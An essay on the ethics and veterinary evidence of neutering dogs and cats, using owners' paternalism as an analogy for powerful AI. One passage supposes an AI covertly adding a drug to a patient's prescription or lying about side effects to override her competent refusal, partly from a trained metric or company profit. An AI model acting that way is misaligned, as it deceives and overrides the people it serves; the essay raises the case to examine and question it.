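# When a more capable agent may override the interests of those it cares for: animal sterilization and AI

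## Why people sterilize animals, and the question this raises about AI

Neutering is any procedure that stops a dog or cat from reproducing. Usually a vet removes the testicles or ovaries, an operation called gonadectomy, which ends both fertility and those organs' production of sex hormones. *Exploring behavioral outcomes of gonadectomy in pets*, a review from July 2026, describes gonadectomy as the most common procedure vets perform on dogs. The animal is usually healthy beforehand and cannot consent, and the operation is irreversible. Most owners who arrange it are fond of the animal, and many think they are being kind.

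Ethicists and vets disagree about when owners should sterilize their pets, and their disagreement bears on a question about artificial intelligence (AI). People may come to live alongside AI systems that know more than they do, hold power over them and want them to do well. Pet owners are already in roughly the position those systems would be in. They are caretakers, meaning agents who have power over another being and act at least partly for its good.

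### What each method removes

Castration removes a dog's testicles, and with them its supply of testosterone. Testosterone normally limits how much luteinising hormone is released by the pituitary gland, at the base of the brain. Without testosterone, the level of luteinising hormone stays above normal. In a December 2025 policy on neutering, two British veterinary associations, BVA and BSAVA, report a hypothesis that this excess contributes to some of the diseases of neutered dogs.

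Spaying is the female counterpart. The vet removes the ovaries, with or without the uterus, through an open incision or by keyhole surgery. Either way, the animal stops producing ovarian hormones and no longer comes into heat, the recurring period when a female is fertile and attracts males.

Two other operations end fertility without stopping the animal's sex hormones. In a vasectomy, the vet ties or seals the ducts that carry sperm out of the testicles, so the male keeps his testosterone and any behaviour that depends on it. In an ovary-sparing spay, the vet removes the uterus but leaves the ovaries, so the female still has her cycles and attracts males. Both operations are rare in the UK. BVA and BSAVA note that most surgeons find a vasectomy longer and more complex than a castration. Surgeons have reversed some vasectomies in small studies, but owners cannot rely on reversal.

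Deslorelin is a hormone implant that suppresses fertility temporarily. It first stimulates and then shuts down the chain of signals that runs from the brain to the testicles. Testosterone therefore rises briefly at first, and some male dogs become more sexual or more aggressive towards other males. In male dogs the implant takes effect within six weeks and lasts six to twelve months, depending on the dose. Sperm and testosterone usually return to normal within a few months after that. UK vets may also use the implant in male cats, and in female puppies to delay the first heat. It needs no anaesthetic, and it lets an owner who is unsure about permanent surgery try something close to castration first, though a dog's behaviour on the implant does not reliably predict its behaviour after castration.

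### How common it is

UK owners had neutered 64% of dogs and 84% of cats, according to the *PAW Mini Report 2025*, a survey the veterinary charity PDSA ran in the winter of 2024–25. *Dog Neuter, Yes or No?* (Arroube and Pereira, 2025) also puts the US share of dogs at about 64%. The American Veterinary Medical Association's *Chart of the month* gives 87.3 million American pet dogs in 2025, so roughly 56 million must be neutered. Estimates vary between surveys (Arroube and Pereira give only 54% for UK dogs), but the differences between places are too large for that to explain. In Ireland the figure is 47%. In the owner survey reported in *Pet Dog Choice in Hong Kong and Mainland China*, about 90% of the Hong Kong dogs and about 56% of the mainland dogs were neutered.

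Some laws require sterilization and others restrict it. About 32 American states require dogs or cats adopted from shelters to be sterilized. Norway forbids neutering unless it is strictly necessary, and German law allows it only for health reasons or to control populations. *Unwanted Desires* (Corr, Sandøe and Palmer 2017) points out that Sweden banned castrating male dogs without a medical reason until 1988. Vets in all these countries have access to the same research, so the rules probably differ because people disagree about what they owe the animal and how far they trust owners to prevent litters by other means.

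### What makes an act paternalistic

Owners often defend neutering as being for the animal's own good. That is the language of paternalism, and the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's entry on the subject, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, offers a definition precise enough to test the claim. One party acts paternalistically towards another when three conditions hold:

1. The act interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy.
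2. The other has not consented.
3. The first party acts only because it believes that the act will improve the other's welfare, or in some way promote the other's interests, values or good.

A dog taken to be sterilized meets the second condition even if it does not refuse, because it never learns of the decision and so has not consented to it. It is less clear that the first condition applies, since people disagree about whether dogs have autonomy. But dogs make choices and resist, and *The autonomy principle in companion veterinary medicine* (Hiestand, 2022) cites experiments in which animals express preferences about their surroundings. Castration changes what a dog will later seek and permanently rules out mating, which seems enough to count as interference.

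The word "only" in the third condition causes the most problems because people often have mixed motives. On a strict reading, an owner who castrates a dog partly for its health and partly to protect the furniture has not acted paternalistically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy itself raises the question of whether the clause is too strong. It is more useful to consider each reason separately and ask whom it serves.

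This report also uses the broader term "override," which means to act against what a being wants or has an interest in, whatever the motive. Advising a being or declining to help it does not count as overriding it. The kind of paternalism at issue here is only one form of overriding.

### Who benefits

Some of the benefits go to the animal. A spayed female cannot become pregnant, and if her uterus is removed she cannot develop pyometra, a womb infection that can require life-saving surgery. A castrated male cannot get testicular cancer. Neutered tomcats fight less, so they catch fewer of the viruses that spread through fighting. The drawbacks for the animal are the surgery itself and some long-term health risks, which depend on species, breed, sex and age.

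Other benefits concern offspring. A female cat can have up to eighteen kittens in a year, and many unwanted kittens and puppies end up in shelters or on the street. Some owners also want to avoid passing on a hereditary disease. In England, the rules on licensed breeding forbid keeping a dog for breeding if its genes, build or health make it reasonable to expect harm to its puppies. These benefits are peculiar because the animals supposedly spared never exist.

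Neutering also benefits the public, because castrated dogs stray less and so cause less nuisance and fewer accidental litters. British law makes neutering compulsory for some banned breeds, partly, it seems, to reduce aggression, although BVA and BSAVA say that newer research weakens the case for this. Wildlife is relevant mainly because cats hunt. In the PDSA survey, 37% of cat owners listed hunting among their cat's daily opportunities for exercise. Neutered cats can still hunt, so any benefit to birds and mice comes chiefly from there being fewer cats.

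Sterilization also benefits the owner, who will not have to find homes for a litter, keep a female indoors while she is in heat, or live with a tomcat that sprays the walls. According to Arroube and Pereira, 58% of Dutch owners of neutered dogs gave correcting unwanted behaviour as a reason for the operation, and they named aggression most often. It is people who judge which behaviour is unwanted, though some of these owners may also have been thinking of the dog, since a dog that bites can lose its home.

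Only the first group of reasons is paternalistic. An owner who spays a cat to prevent pyometra acts for the cat's good, but one who spays her because the shelters are full burdens her to spare other animals, which needs a different justification. In *Robbing PETA to Spay Paul*, Boonin (2003) thought that people mostly rely on this second kind of reason in practice. He had seen bumper stickers urging people to neuter their pets because there are not enough homes, but none saying that the pets would be glad to be neutered.

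Survey answers only partly support his view. For dogs, respondents in *The Views of the UK Public Towards Routine Neutering of Dogs and Cats* gave their highest scores to preventing reproductive disease, preventing unwanted puppies, and keeping genetic disease or unwanted traits out of the next generation. For cats, preventing unwanted kittens came first, disease second and unwanted behaviour third. So the animal's health ranks high among the reasons people endorse, but we can't tell from these scores whether people would neuter their animals for that reason alone.

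Thought experiments come closer to isolating the animal's own interests. Boonin imagines an owner who knows for certain that a cat will never breed, and who asks a vet whether to spay her merely to lower her risk of cancer. He expected that the vet would probably say no. Corr and colleagues consider a more ordinary case, in which dogs in towns and suburbs are always restrained outdoors, so that pregnancy is impossible or extremely unlikely. Without offspring to consider, most of the public's interest also disappears, and the remaining considerations are the dog's health and comfort and the owner's convenience. Corr and colleagues conclude that health may still justify spaying a female, but does not justify castrating most males. Their conclusion depends on disputed medical evidence, but their method is sound whatever that evidence shows. They set aside the benefits to everyone else and ask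 whether the benefit to the animal is enough to justify sterilization.

### The owner as judge

In practice the owner decides how much weight to give each of these reasons, and the owner is one of those who benefit. People do not normally let a party to a dispute rule on it. A dog depends on its owner for food, movement, medical care and a home, and the same owner judges whether the operation is good for the dog. Affection does not remove this conflict of interest and may make it harder to see, because owners who love their dog have little cause to suspect their own motives. Love and self-interest are also hard to separate here. 59% of owners told PDSA that they got their pet for love and affection or because it makes them happy, and 91% agreed that owning it improves their life.

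Vets are at best a partial check on owners. Hiestand argues that the profession has borrowed the idea of patient autonomy from human medicine and wrongly applied it to owners. An owner who signs a consent form is exercising a right over property, and the form protects the owner and the vet. British vets swear to put the animal's welfare above all, but their regulator's guidance also directs them to consider the client's needs and circumstances, and lets them override an owner's specific wishes only on exceptional welfare grounds. Hiestand's main example concerns euthanasia, not neutering. Owners who cannot bear to lose a dying animal put off euthanasia, and the animal goes on suffering while they come to terms with the loss. Here the owners' attachment to the animal, rather than cruelty or laziness, conflicts with its interests.

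The choice of method gives a clue to how much the conflict matters. A vasectomy would prevent litters and let the dog keep his hormones, but owners and vets nearly always choose castration. One explanation is that owners also expect castration to make the dog quieter. Castration is also quicker, more surgeons know how to do it, and it protects against some prostate disease. The medical argument for removing a female's ovaries is stronger still. The preference for removing the testes or ovaries is therefore weak evidence of self-interest, though it does show that birth control cannot be the whole reason.

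Habit also matters. PDSA reports neutering as preventive care, alongside vaccination and microchipping, while its list of "mutilations" covers docked tails, cropped ears, missing dew claws and debarking. There are decent grounds for this distinction, since neutering can have medical and population benefits that ear cropping lacks. But an owner who sees neutering on the same checklist as vaccination has little prompting to ask whose interests it serves. Some owners do think about it. *Sold a pup?*, a British cohort study from 2026, found that 59% of dogs with a recorded status were neutered by 21 months. Of the 385 owners whose dogs were still intact, 247 were undecided.

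An owner's interest can also become the animal's. When a family will take in a stray cat only if they can spay her, the operation is good for her because it gets her a home. Boonin considers this defence and rejects it because it would also allow a researcher to take strays off the street and do anything to them that left their lives no worse overall than life on the street. This comparison is harsh on families who offer the cat much more than bare survival. But the family still sets the condition that makes the operation a benefit, and a caretaker with enough power can make almost any imposition look good for the other party by controlling the alternative.

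An owner who benefits from sterilizing an animal may still have decided rightly. Parents who vaccinate a child also save themselves some sleepless nights, and that doesn't make the vaccination any less justified. But a caretaker's stake in the outcome makes their own assurance less reliable, so anyone who wants to know whether the operation was justified has to look at the reasons directly.

### The same question about AI

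Much of the worry about AI concerns systems that are indifferent or hostile to people. Suppose instead that an AI wants what is good for people, knows more than they do about what will happen to them, and has power over their lives. When, if ever, may it override them? The comparison with pets is an old one. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky is said to have remarked that, if we are lucky, the machines might keep us as pets. The comparison is more useful as a test of arguments than as a prediction. If "I know better, and it is for your own good" justifies an owner in neutering a dog, what else has to be true before it justifies an AI in overriding a person?

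A seriously ill woman of sound mind might refuse a treatment her doctors offer, even though an AI with an excellent record predicts that it would add years to her life. She understands the doctors' explanation, but she may dread the side effects or have watched a relative go through the same thing.

The AI can leave the decision with her while telling her the prediction, asking what troubles her about the treatment, and arguing for it. It overrides her if it brings the treatment about anyway, for instance by adding the drug to another prescription or by lying about the side effects until she agrees. Lying overrides her as much as force does; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it among the clear cases of interference. If the AI does this solely for her sake, it meets all three conditions of paternalism, and does so more clearly than most owners who neuter a dog. The AI may also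 have its own stake in the outcome. The company that runs it might profit from the treatment, or its training might have taught it to measure success by how long its users live, so that her refusal would count as its failure.

Medicine has a settled answer for human doctors. Under the British test of capacity, which Hiestand sets out, a patient must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. The woman can do all of this, so under the professional guidance that Hiestand quotes, her doctors must respect her refusal even if they think it irrational, and must not press her to accept their advice. John Stuart Mill's presumption, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, also supports her, because it requires those who favour paternalism towards an adult of sound mind to justify it, whereas for a child the burden falls on those who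 oppose it. Only a hard paternalist, who accepts interference even with informed and competent choices, could approve of treating her against her will. The dispute is over whether the answer would change if the judge were much more capable than any doctor.

She differs from a dog in ways that any comparison must account for. She understands what the treatment would do to her and what refusing it would mean. She can answer the AI, correct it where it has misjudged what she cares about, and give her own reasons. A dog can object too, and Hiestand notes that vets usually respond with restraint or training. But the dog is objecting to the handling and the needle and has no idea what sterility is, while she objects to the treatment itself. She also makes plans, and may already have decided how to spend the time she expects to have.

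## What neutering does to dogs and cats

An owner who neuters a dog for its own good assumes that the dog will be better off without its gonads. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption using the records of tens of thousands of dogs and far fewer cats. The results vary with species, sex, breed and age at surgery, and many are less certain than the size of the studies suggests.

Owners, not researchers, decide which animals to neuter. People who pay for the operation may also vaccinate their dogs, keep them on a lead and take them to the vet sooner. If their dogs outlive intact ones (those never neutered), the operation may not be the reason. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that some other factor affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Confounding can also make neutering look harmful. An owner may castrate a dog because it already bites, which raises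 the rate of biting among castrated dogs in a survey. In *Sterilisation*, a review for British vets, Sturgess (2023) adds that many of the studies are small, are based on old records and cover a single breed or population.

### Lifespan

In *Reproductive Capability Is Associated with Lifespan and Cause of Death*, Hoffman, Creevy and Promislow (2013) collected the records of 70,574 dogs that died at North American veterinary teaching hospitals between 1984 and 2004. The neutered dogs died at an average age of 9.4 years and the intact dogs at 7.9. Hoffman and colleagues put the gain in life expectancy at 13.8% for males and 26.3% for females. Sturgess considers longer life the most compelling reason to castrate a male dog, if the effect is real.

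It may be smaller than it looks, because of survival bias. Imagine 100 puppies. Twenty die at six months, before any owner has got round to neutering, and the other 80 all live to exactly 12. Owners neuter 40 of those 80. The neutered dogs then live 12 years on average. The intact group consists of the other 40 dogs that reached 12 and the 20 that died as puppies, so its average is

(20 × 0.5 + 40 × 12) ÷ 60 ≈ 8.2 years.

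In this example, neutering appears to add almost four years of life even though it has no effect on lifespan. A dog has to survive long enough to have the operation, so every dog that dies before then is counted as intact.

Hoffman and colleagues left out dogs under one year old, so puppy deaths cannot explain their result, but later deaths can cause the same bias. If a car kills an intact dog at two, the dog counts as intact even if its owner would have neutered it at three. Pyometra, a womb infection, may add to the bias in older females. The usual treatment is to remove the uterus and ovaries, so a female who survives pyometra at nine and dies at thirteen could count as a long-lived neutered dog. The hospital records did not give the age at neutering, so Hoffman and colleagues could not correct for any of this. They argued that the limits of the data should affect both groups in proportion.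 That need not be true, because deaths before neutering, as in the puppy example, lower only the intact dogs' average.

The remedy is to count each dog's time before surgery as intact and its time after surgery as neutered. In the example, the 20 deaths then fall in a period when every puppy was intact, and the two groups do equally well afterward. This requires the date of each dog's surgery, which large databases often lack.

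Teaching hospitals also see an unusual selection of dogs, mostly ones their own vets have referred for something serious. Because of this referral-hospital bias, neither average age should be read as the lifespan of ordinary pets. The bias also distorts the comparison if owners of neutered dogs are more or less likely than other owners to seek a specialist. When Urfer, Kaeberlein and colleagues (2020) studied 20,970 dogs in *Lifespan of companion dogs seen in three independent primary care veterinary clinics*, nobody had yet published lifespan data from ordinary independent American clinics. British data did exist and, according to Sturgess, led to conclusions similar to Hoffman's. So referral bias probably did not create the whole difference, but using data from ordinary clinics does not by itself remove survival bias.

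Neutered and intact dogs also tended to die of different causes. After allowing for age, neutered dogs of both sexes had nearly 40% lower odds of having died from infection or injury, about 50% higher odds of having died from cancer, and about 70% higher odds of having died from immune disease. Intact males roam and fight more, which would explain some of the difference in injuries and infections. Better vaccination of neutered dogs might also explain some of the difference in infections. Hoffman and colleagues doubted that money mattered much, because every owner in the data could afford a referral hospital, but an owner who pays for a specialist when a dog is dying may not have had it vaccinated as a puppy. Every dog in the data was dead, so these odds reflect each cause's share of deaths, not a dog's risk of dying from it. If fewer neutered dogs died from injuries and infections, cancer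 would make up a larger share of their deaths even if neutering had no effect on cancer.

In *Desexing Dogs*, Urfer and Kaeberlein (2019) reviewed the wider literature and found that neutered females consistently live longer. Studies of males disagree, and those that find an advantage find a smaller one. BVA and BSAVA report studies in which neutered dogs of some breeds, notably Rottweilers, lived shorter lives. A modest gain in lifespan is therefore plausible for females, but males might gain nothing. Even if the gain were certain, it would not show how good the extra years were.

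### Joint disease and cancer in different breeds

The strongest evidence of harm comes from one hospital at the University of California, Davis. In *Neutering Dogs*, Torres de la Riva, Hart and colleagues (2013) examined its records for 759 golden retrievers aged one to eight. They knew when each dog had been neutered and counted its time before surgery as intact, so they avoided the main error in the puppy example. They classed the dogs as intact, neutered before their first birthday, or neutered later.

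Dogs neutered early had more joint disease. Hip dysplasia, a badly formed hip joint, affected 10.3% of early-neutered males and 5.1% of intact males. Tears of the cruciate ligament, which stabilizes the knee, occurred in 5.1% of early-neutered males and 7.7% of early-neutered females, but in no intact dogs. Almost 10% of early-neutered males had lymphoma, three times the rate in intact males. Haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels, was linked to late spaying, affecting 7.4% of late-spayed females and 1.6% of intact ones.

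Those last percentages amount to five dogs out of 68 and two out of 123. The estimated increase was sixfold, with a margin of error from 1.2-fold to 31-fold. Using three more years of records from the same hospital, Hart, Hart and colleagues (2014), in *Long-Term Health Effects of Neutering Dogs*, found a smaller difference. Three of 116 late-spayed golden retrievers and two of 165 intact ones had haemangiosarcoma, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

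The joint findings held up much better. The 2014 study covered 1,015 golden retrievers and 1,500 Labradors, breeds of similar size and build. About 5% of intact dogs in both breeds had at least one of three joint disorders. Among golden retrievers neutered before six months, 27% of males and 20% of females did, compared with only about 12% of either sex among Labradors neutered that early. Neutering made little difference to cancer in Labradors, but among female golden retrievers, 3% of intact dogs had at least one of three cancers, compared with between 8% and 14% of spayed ones, depending on age at surgery. That difference only just reached statistical significance when Hart and colleagues pooled the dogs spayed after six months.

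*Assisting Decision-Making on Age of Neutering for 35 Breeds of Dogs* (Hart, Hart and colleagues, 2020) extended the work to 35 breeds, counting three sizes of poodle separately. The table shows the share of dogs in five of the larger breeds that had at least one joint disorder.

| Breed | Intact males | Males neutered before 6 months | Intact females | Females spayed before 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
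| Golden retriever | 5% | 25% | 4% | 18% |
| Labrador | 6% | 13% | 6% | 11–12% |
| German shepherd | 6% | 19% | 5% | 20% |
| Rottweiler | 8% | 10% | 16% | 43% |
| Bulldog | 7% | 15% | 5% | 18% |

The bulldog differences were not statistically significant. Male Rottweilers had the highest rate of joint disease, 22%, when neutered between six and eleven months. Small breeds such as Chihuahuas, pugs and Yorkshire terriers had almost no joint disease whether neutered or not. Great Danes showed no increase either, so size isn't the whole explanation. Hart and colleagues concluded that, for most breeds, owners could choose the age of neutering without raising the risk of these diseases.

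Some individual results in the study deserve little trust. Every female Saint Bernard spayed before six months had a joint disorder, but the study included only 23 spayed Saint Bernards of any age. The study also covered two kinds of disease, two sexes, four ages at neutering and 35 breeds, which allows as many as 560 comparisons, so some would look significant by chance. Among male standard poodles, cancer rose to 27% in dogs neutered at one year old, but this was an isolated spike. A pattern that recurs across several large breeds is much less likely to be due to chance.

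The intact dogs were also younger when the hospital last saw them, by about a year in females, so they had less time to fall ill. Hart and colleagues checked for this by looking only at dogs seen at eight or older in the three breeds with the most records. The gap remained, with joint disease in 33% of male German shepherds neutered by six months and 2% of intact ones. There were too few such dogs for a proper test, but the check makes age an unlikely explanation for the joint results.

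These three studies are not independent, because they all drew on one hospital and the later ones reused many of the same dogs. Hart and colleagues cite some outside support from the Golden Retriever Lifetime Project, which also linked neutering before six months to cruciate injuries. BVA and BSAVA conclude from this line of research, which includes the companion paper *Assisting Decision-Making on Age of Neutering for Mixed Breed Dogs*, that neutering before one year may raise the risk of joint disease in mixed-breed dogs over 20 kg. RCVS Knowledge (2020), a British veterinary charity, updated its reading list in January 2026. The list includes a 2024 study by Arnason and colleagues of five more breeds and a 2025 analysis by Low of 20,590 dogs, which linked cruciate disease to lifetime hormone exposure, though the relationship was not linear.

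Stefano Romagnoli, a specialist in animal reproduction, reviewed this literature in 2025. As BVA and BSAVA summarize him, there is reasonable evidence that neutering raises the risk of cruciate disease in golden retrievers and many large breeds, of bone cancer in Rottweilers and large breeds generally, and of two other cancers in female golden retrievers. A large relative increase can add few cases if the disease is rare, and BVA and BSAVA point out that doubling a 0.5% risk produces a 1% risk. But the Davis figures imply around 20 extra cases of joint disease per 100 male golden retrievers neutered at five months.

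### How losing the gonads could cause disease

Gonadectomized animals lack the sex hormones that normally suppress luteinising hormone, so its level stays high for the rest of their lives. Researchers have found receptors for luteinising hormone outside the gonads in dogs, including in the thyroid and adrenal glands, gut, cruciate ligaments and lymphocytes, the white blood cells that become cancerous in lymphoma. BVA and BSAVA describe the hypothesis that years of constant stimulation of these receptors help to cause ligament ruptures and lymphoma in neutered dogs. The locations of the receptors suggest this but do not establish it.

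Hart and colleagues prefer a different explanation for joint disease. Sex hormones help to close the growth plates, the zones near the ends of the long bones where the bone grows. If a vet removes the gonads before the plates close, the legs grow slightly too long and the joints may no longer line up. This would explain why neutering before six months does the most harm and why small dogs are unaffected. Luteinising hormone also rises in neutered Chihuahuas, so that rise alone can't cause joint disease. But the growth plates cannot explain why female golden retrievers seemed to get more cancer even when spayed as adults.

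Weight complicates both accounts, because neutered dogs tend to be heavier and extra weight strains the joints. When Torres de la Riva and colleagues included both body condition and neutering in a statistical model, neither had a significant effect, because the two were too closely correlated for the model to separate them. Yet early-neutered dogs with bad joints were no fatter than those with healthy joints, which suggests that weight was not the main cause.

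### Pyometra, mammary tumours and incontinence

For females, these harms have to be weighed against the diseases that spaying prevents. In most of the 35 breeds at Davis, between 2% and 7% of intact females developed pyometra, but the figure was higher in a few, such as Rottweilers (12%) and the small sample of collies (16%). Pyometra tends to develop later in life, and the records of most dogs stopped well before old age, so the lifetime risk must be higher. No one seriously disputes that spaying removes almost all of this risk. It also spares an old, sick dog from having the same operation as an emergency, when it is far more dangerous.

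Protection against mammary tumours is more doubtful, although vets have long taught it as fact. According to RCVS Knowledge, the advice seems to have rested for a long time on a single 1969 paper. Beauvais and colleagues systematically reviewed the evidence in 2012 and judged it too weak to support firm recommendations. Sturgess still believes in the benefit, citing clinical experience and Swedish insurance data in which 13% of 260,000 intact females had developed mammary tumours by age ten. About half of canine mammary tumours are malignant. The Swedish figure shows that the disease is common in intact dogs, but working out how many tumours spaying would have prevented requires a comparison with similar spayed dogs. Hoffman and colleagues made such a comparison and found that, of eight cancers, only mammary cancer was significantly rarer in neutered dogs.

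The Davis studies found few mammary tumours, but they were poorly suited to detecting them. One study put the median age at diagnosis at 10.1 years, while the average intact female at Davis made her last recorded visit before she was five. In the 2024 guidelines of the World Small Animal Veterinary Association (WSAVA), Romagnoli and colleagues accept that spaying puppies at 6 to 16 weeks reduces mammary cancer, but think the reduction is probably smaller than vets used to believe. The guidelines therefore no longer recommend routinely spaying that early.

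Spaying also makes some females incontinent. The risk is greatest in medium and large breeds, and there is some evidence that it is higher in dogs spayed before six months. At Davis, a quarter of Doberman females spayed that early leaked urine, whereas Hart and colleagues recorded no cases in spayed golden retrievers. Breed therefore gives an owner some idea of the risk.

Castration prevents fewer serious diseases than spaying does. It rules out testicular cancer, but Sturgess notes that castrating a dog after a tumour is found cures the vast majority of cases, as long as someone checks regularly for tumours. Castration also prevents or reduces prostate enlargement in older males. However, Torres de la Riva and colleagues cite a study in which prostate cancer was about four times as frequent in neutered males as in intact ones.

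### Weight and behaviour

Neutered dogs need less energy, move less and eat more, and many get fat as a result. *Influence of Gonadectomy on Canine Behavior* (Palestrini, Mazzola and colleagues, 2021) found no significant change in weight over nine months, but it followed only 48 neutered dogs and 48 intact ones. Based on the larger body of research, BVA and BSAVA treat weight gain as a well-recognized risk that can shorten a dog's life. They stress that owners can prevent it by feeding less, so whether the operation harms the dog in this way depends partly on what the owner does afterwards. Sturgess, who finds no compelling medical reason to castrate males early in life, had his own border terrier neutered and strictly controls its portions.

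Castration reduces roaming, mounting and urine marking by 50% to 70%, according to Sturgess, though studies vary. The evidence that it also reduces aggression, as owners have often hoped, has weakened. BVA and BSAVA report that castration reduces aggression in some dogs but can increase aggression that comes from fear, especially when done before puberty. An increase in fearful biting harms both the dog and its owner.

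*Behavioural risks in female dogs with minimal lifetime exposure to gonadal hormones* (Starling, Fawcett and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the owners of 8,981 spayed females. It excluded dogs spayed to manage their behaviour, which removes the most obvious way that behaviour could have led to spaying rather than the other way round. Owners reported ten mostly unwelcome behaviours less often in dogs that had spent a larger share of their lives with their ovaries, but reported chewing and howling more often. That share falls as a spayed dog gets older, whatever her age at surgery, and age at surgery itself was linked to only five behaviours. The survey is good evidence against the old belief that spaying doesn't affect behaviour, but weaker evidence about the best time to spay.

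### Operations that spare the gonads

If losing the hormones causes the harm, a vasectomy or an ovary-sparing spay should avoid it. Kutzler, a vet who has performed both operations, argues for them on these grounds in *Gonad-Sparing Surgical Sterilization in Dogs* (2020). In her view, dogs need their gonads for normal metabolism, behaviour, joints and resistance to cancer.

Zink, Delgado and Stella tried to test the idea in an online survey of dog owners, which RCVS Knowledge's *Vasectomy and ovary-sparing spay in dogs* (2023) summarizes. They received 6,018 valid responses. Among males, 1,056 were intact and 1,672 castrated, but only 58 had had a vasectomy. Among females, 792 were intact, 2,281 had had an ordinary spay and 159 an ovary-sparing one. The vasectomy and ovary-sparing groups were this small even though the researchers kept the survey open for several more weeks just for dogs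 with those operations.

Longer exposure to sex hormones was associated with fewer health and behaviour problems. But that finding covers all the dogs, including those conventionally neutered early or late. Canine Chronicle's *New Study Compares Health Effects of Spay, Castration, Vasectomy and Ovary-Sparing Spay* reports that when the researchers compared the operations directly, they found few significant differences between dogs whose gonads were removed and dogs that kept them. The researchers suspected they had too few dogs to detect differences. This is quite possible, because if a disease affects one dog in twenty, a group of 58 will contain about three cases.

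*Exploring behavioral outcomes of gonadectomy in pets* reports the survey's rates of problem behaviour as 35% in intact males and 53% in castrated ones, and 28% in intact females and 41% in spayed ones. But females with an ovary-sparing spay, who kept their ovaries, had a rate of 43%, close to that of ordinary spayed females, which doesn't fit the theory well. Perhaps owners who have their dogs sterilized are also more likely to report problems, or perhaps the 41% and 43% figures hide other differences between the groups. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because it recruited owners through an organization that promotes responsible breeding, relied on their memories, and compared groups of different average ages.

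An ovary-sparing spay prevents pyometra if the surgeon removes the whole uterus, but unlike a standard spay, it doesn't reduce the risk of hormone-driven mammary tumours. For now, the case for hormone-sparing operations rests mostly on a plausible mechanism.

### Cats

Cats vary less than dogs in size and build, and the harms seen in neutered large dogs have not been found in cats. As in dogs, neutering delays the closing of the growth plates, but Sturgess found no sign that this gives cats longer legs or more fractures. One study followed shelter kittens to age two and found no difference in health problems between those neutered at two to three months and those neutered at six to eight months.

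The benefits are also larger. Sturgess cites a 1968 study in which intact females had seven times the risk of mammary tumours, and about 95% of these tumours are malignant in cats. An intact female who goes outdoors faces repeated pregnancies and harassment by males, and one kept indoors while in heat may find the confinement very stressful. Outdoor tomcats fight less after castration, so they get fewer wounds and infections. The operation is safe, though not completely. At one high-volume clinic, 34 of 71,557 cats (about one in 2,100) died within a day of surgery, and females had twice the risk of males.

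Neutered cats reportedly live one to four years longer than intact ones, a figure BVA and BSAVA take from the WSAVA guidelines. This comparison is severely confounded because neutered cats more often have owners, vets and a warm place to sleep, while many intact cats live on the street. Most pet cats are neutered, so researchers struggle to find well-kept intact cats for comparison and might have missed some harms. The one well-established harm is weight gain, which careful feeding can control.

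BVA and BSAVA judge that the health risks and benefits alone are about even for both species. The case for neutering is clearer in cats because of how most of them live. A female that roams will usually meet other cats, so she is likely to have repeated litters unless she is spayed. A cat that never goes outside has less to gain. Spaying still helps an indoor female avoid tumours and the restlessness of being in heat, but a male kept alone indoors is already unable to fight other cats.

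### Which animals gain and which may lose

Veterinary advice now reflects these differences. BVA and BSAVA recommend neutering cats of both sexes at about 16 weeks, unless the owner plans to breed from them or there is a clinical reason not to. They recommend spaying female dogs between 12 and 23 months of age, depending on when the breed matures. They make no general recommendation to castrate male dogs, but advise vets to consider the dog's breed and way of life and normally to wait until it is physically mature.

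Outdoor cats, especially females, benefit most from neutering. Most female dogs probably benefit too if they are spayed as adults, mainly because pyometra is common and dangerous. That conclusion is weaker for female golden retrievers, which Hart and colleagues advise leaving intact, or spaying at one year and watching closely for cancer.

Neutering is most likely to leave large dogs worse off if it is done before they finish growing, as when a male German shepherd is castrated at five months. Waiting until he is grown would avoid much of the damage to his joints, so an owner who wants him castrated has little medical reason to hurry. Castration may also leave a fearful male worse off, because it can increase his fear.

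The evidence doesn't clearly show whether neutering benefits a healthy adult male dog of an ordinary breed. He might live slightly longer, or the apparent gain might be an artifact of the records. He would have fewer prostate problems, but would probably gain weight unless his owner fed him less. Data on 58 dogs from an online survey cannot show whether he would do better with a vasectomy.

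## How the measure of welfare changes the verdict

Suppose an owner knew exactly how long a dog would live with and without neutering, which diseases it would get and how it would behave. To judge whether neutering would make the dog better off, the owner would still have to choose a welfare measure, the quantity that shows how well a life is going. Lifespan is the easiest to record, but few people think a longer life is better regardless of its quality.

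### Three accounts of welfare

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes. Each is an account of what is good for someone in itself, not just as a means to something else.

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. Jeremy Bentham thought the value of a pleasure depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine. The machine would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, and you would never know they weren't real. If only feelings matter, plugging in would be good for you, but many people think it would be a terrible mistake.

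Desire theories avoid this problem, because someone who wants to write a novel does not get what they want by hallucinating one. But people can want things out of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan who grew up in a monastery and may now leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He stays, because he has no idea what either life would be like. To handle such cases, some theorists hold that the best life for a person is the one they would want if they knew all the facts.

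Objective-list theories hold that some things are good even for people who neither want nor enjoy them. Knowledge and friendship are common candidates. Autonomy, meaning running one's own life in an informed and reflective way, can be another. For animals, the usual candidate is natural behaviour. Critics find these theories elitist, and some philosophers compromise by counting a listed good only when the person also wants or enjoys it.

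### What animal scientists observe and what they assume

A dog cannot report how its life is going, so an assessor using the Five Domains model, which dates from 1994, infers its mental state (the fifth domain) from evidence about its nutrition, physical environment, health and behaviour. The assessor can see a wound, or a dog straining to reach another dog, but has to infer the pain or the frustration. The model is close to hedonism, since Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues (2020) hold in *The 2020 Five Domains Model* that what matters to animals is their subjective experience. They include sexual activity and care of the young among the things that may give animals pleasure, but an assessor may credit an opportunity only if the animal uses it.

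Assessors grade harms from A (none) to E (very severe) and benefits from 0 to +++. Mellor and colleagues reject numerical grades because they would make the assessment look more precise than it can be. They also reject a single score for overall quality of life, because nobody can determine how to weigh one feeling against another.

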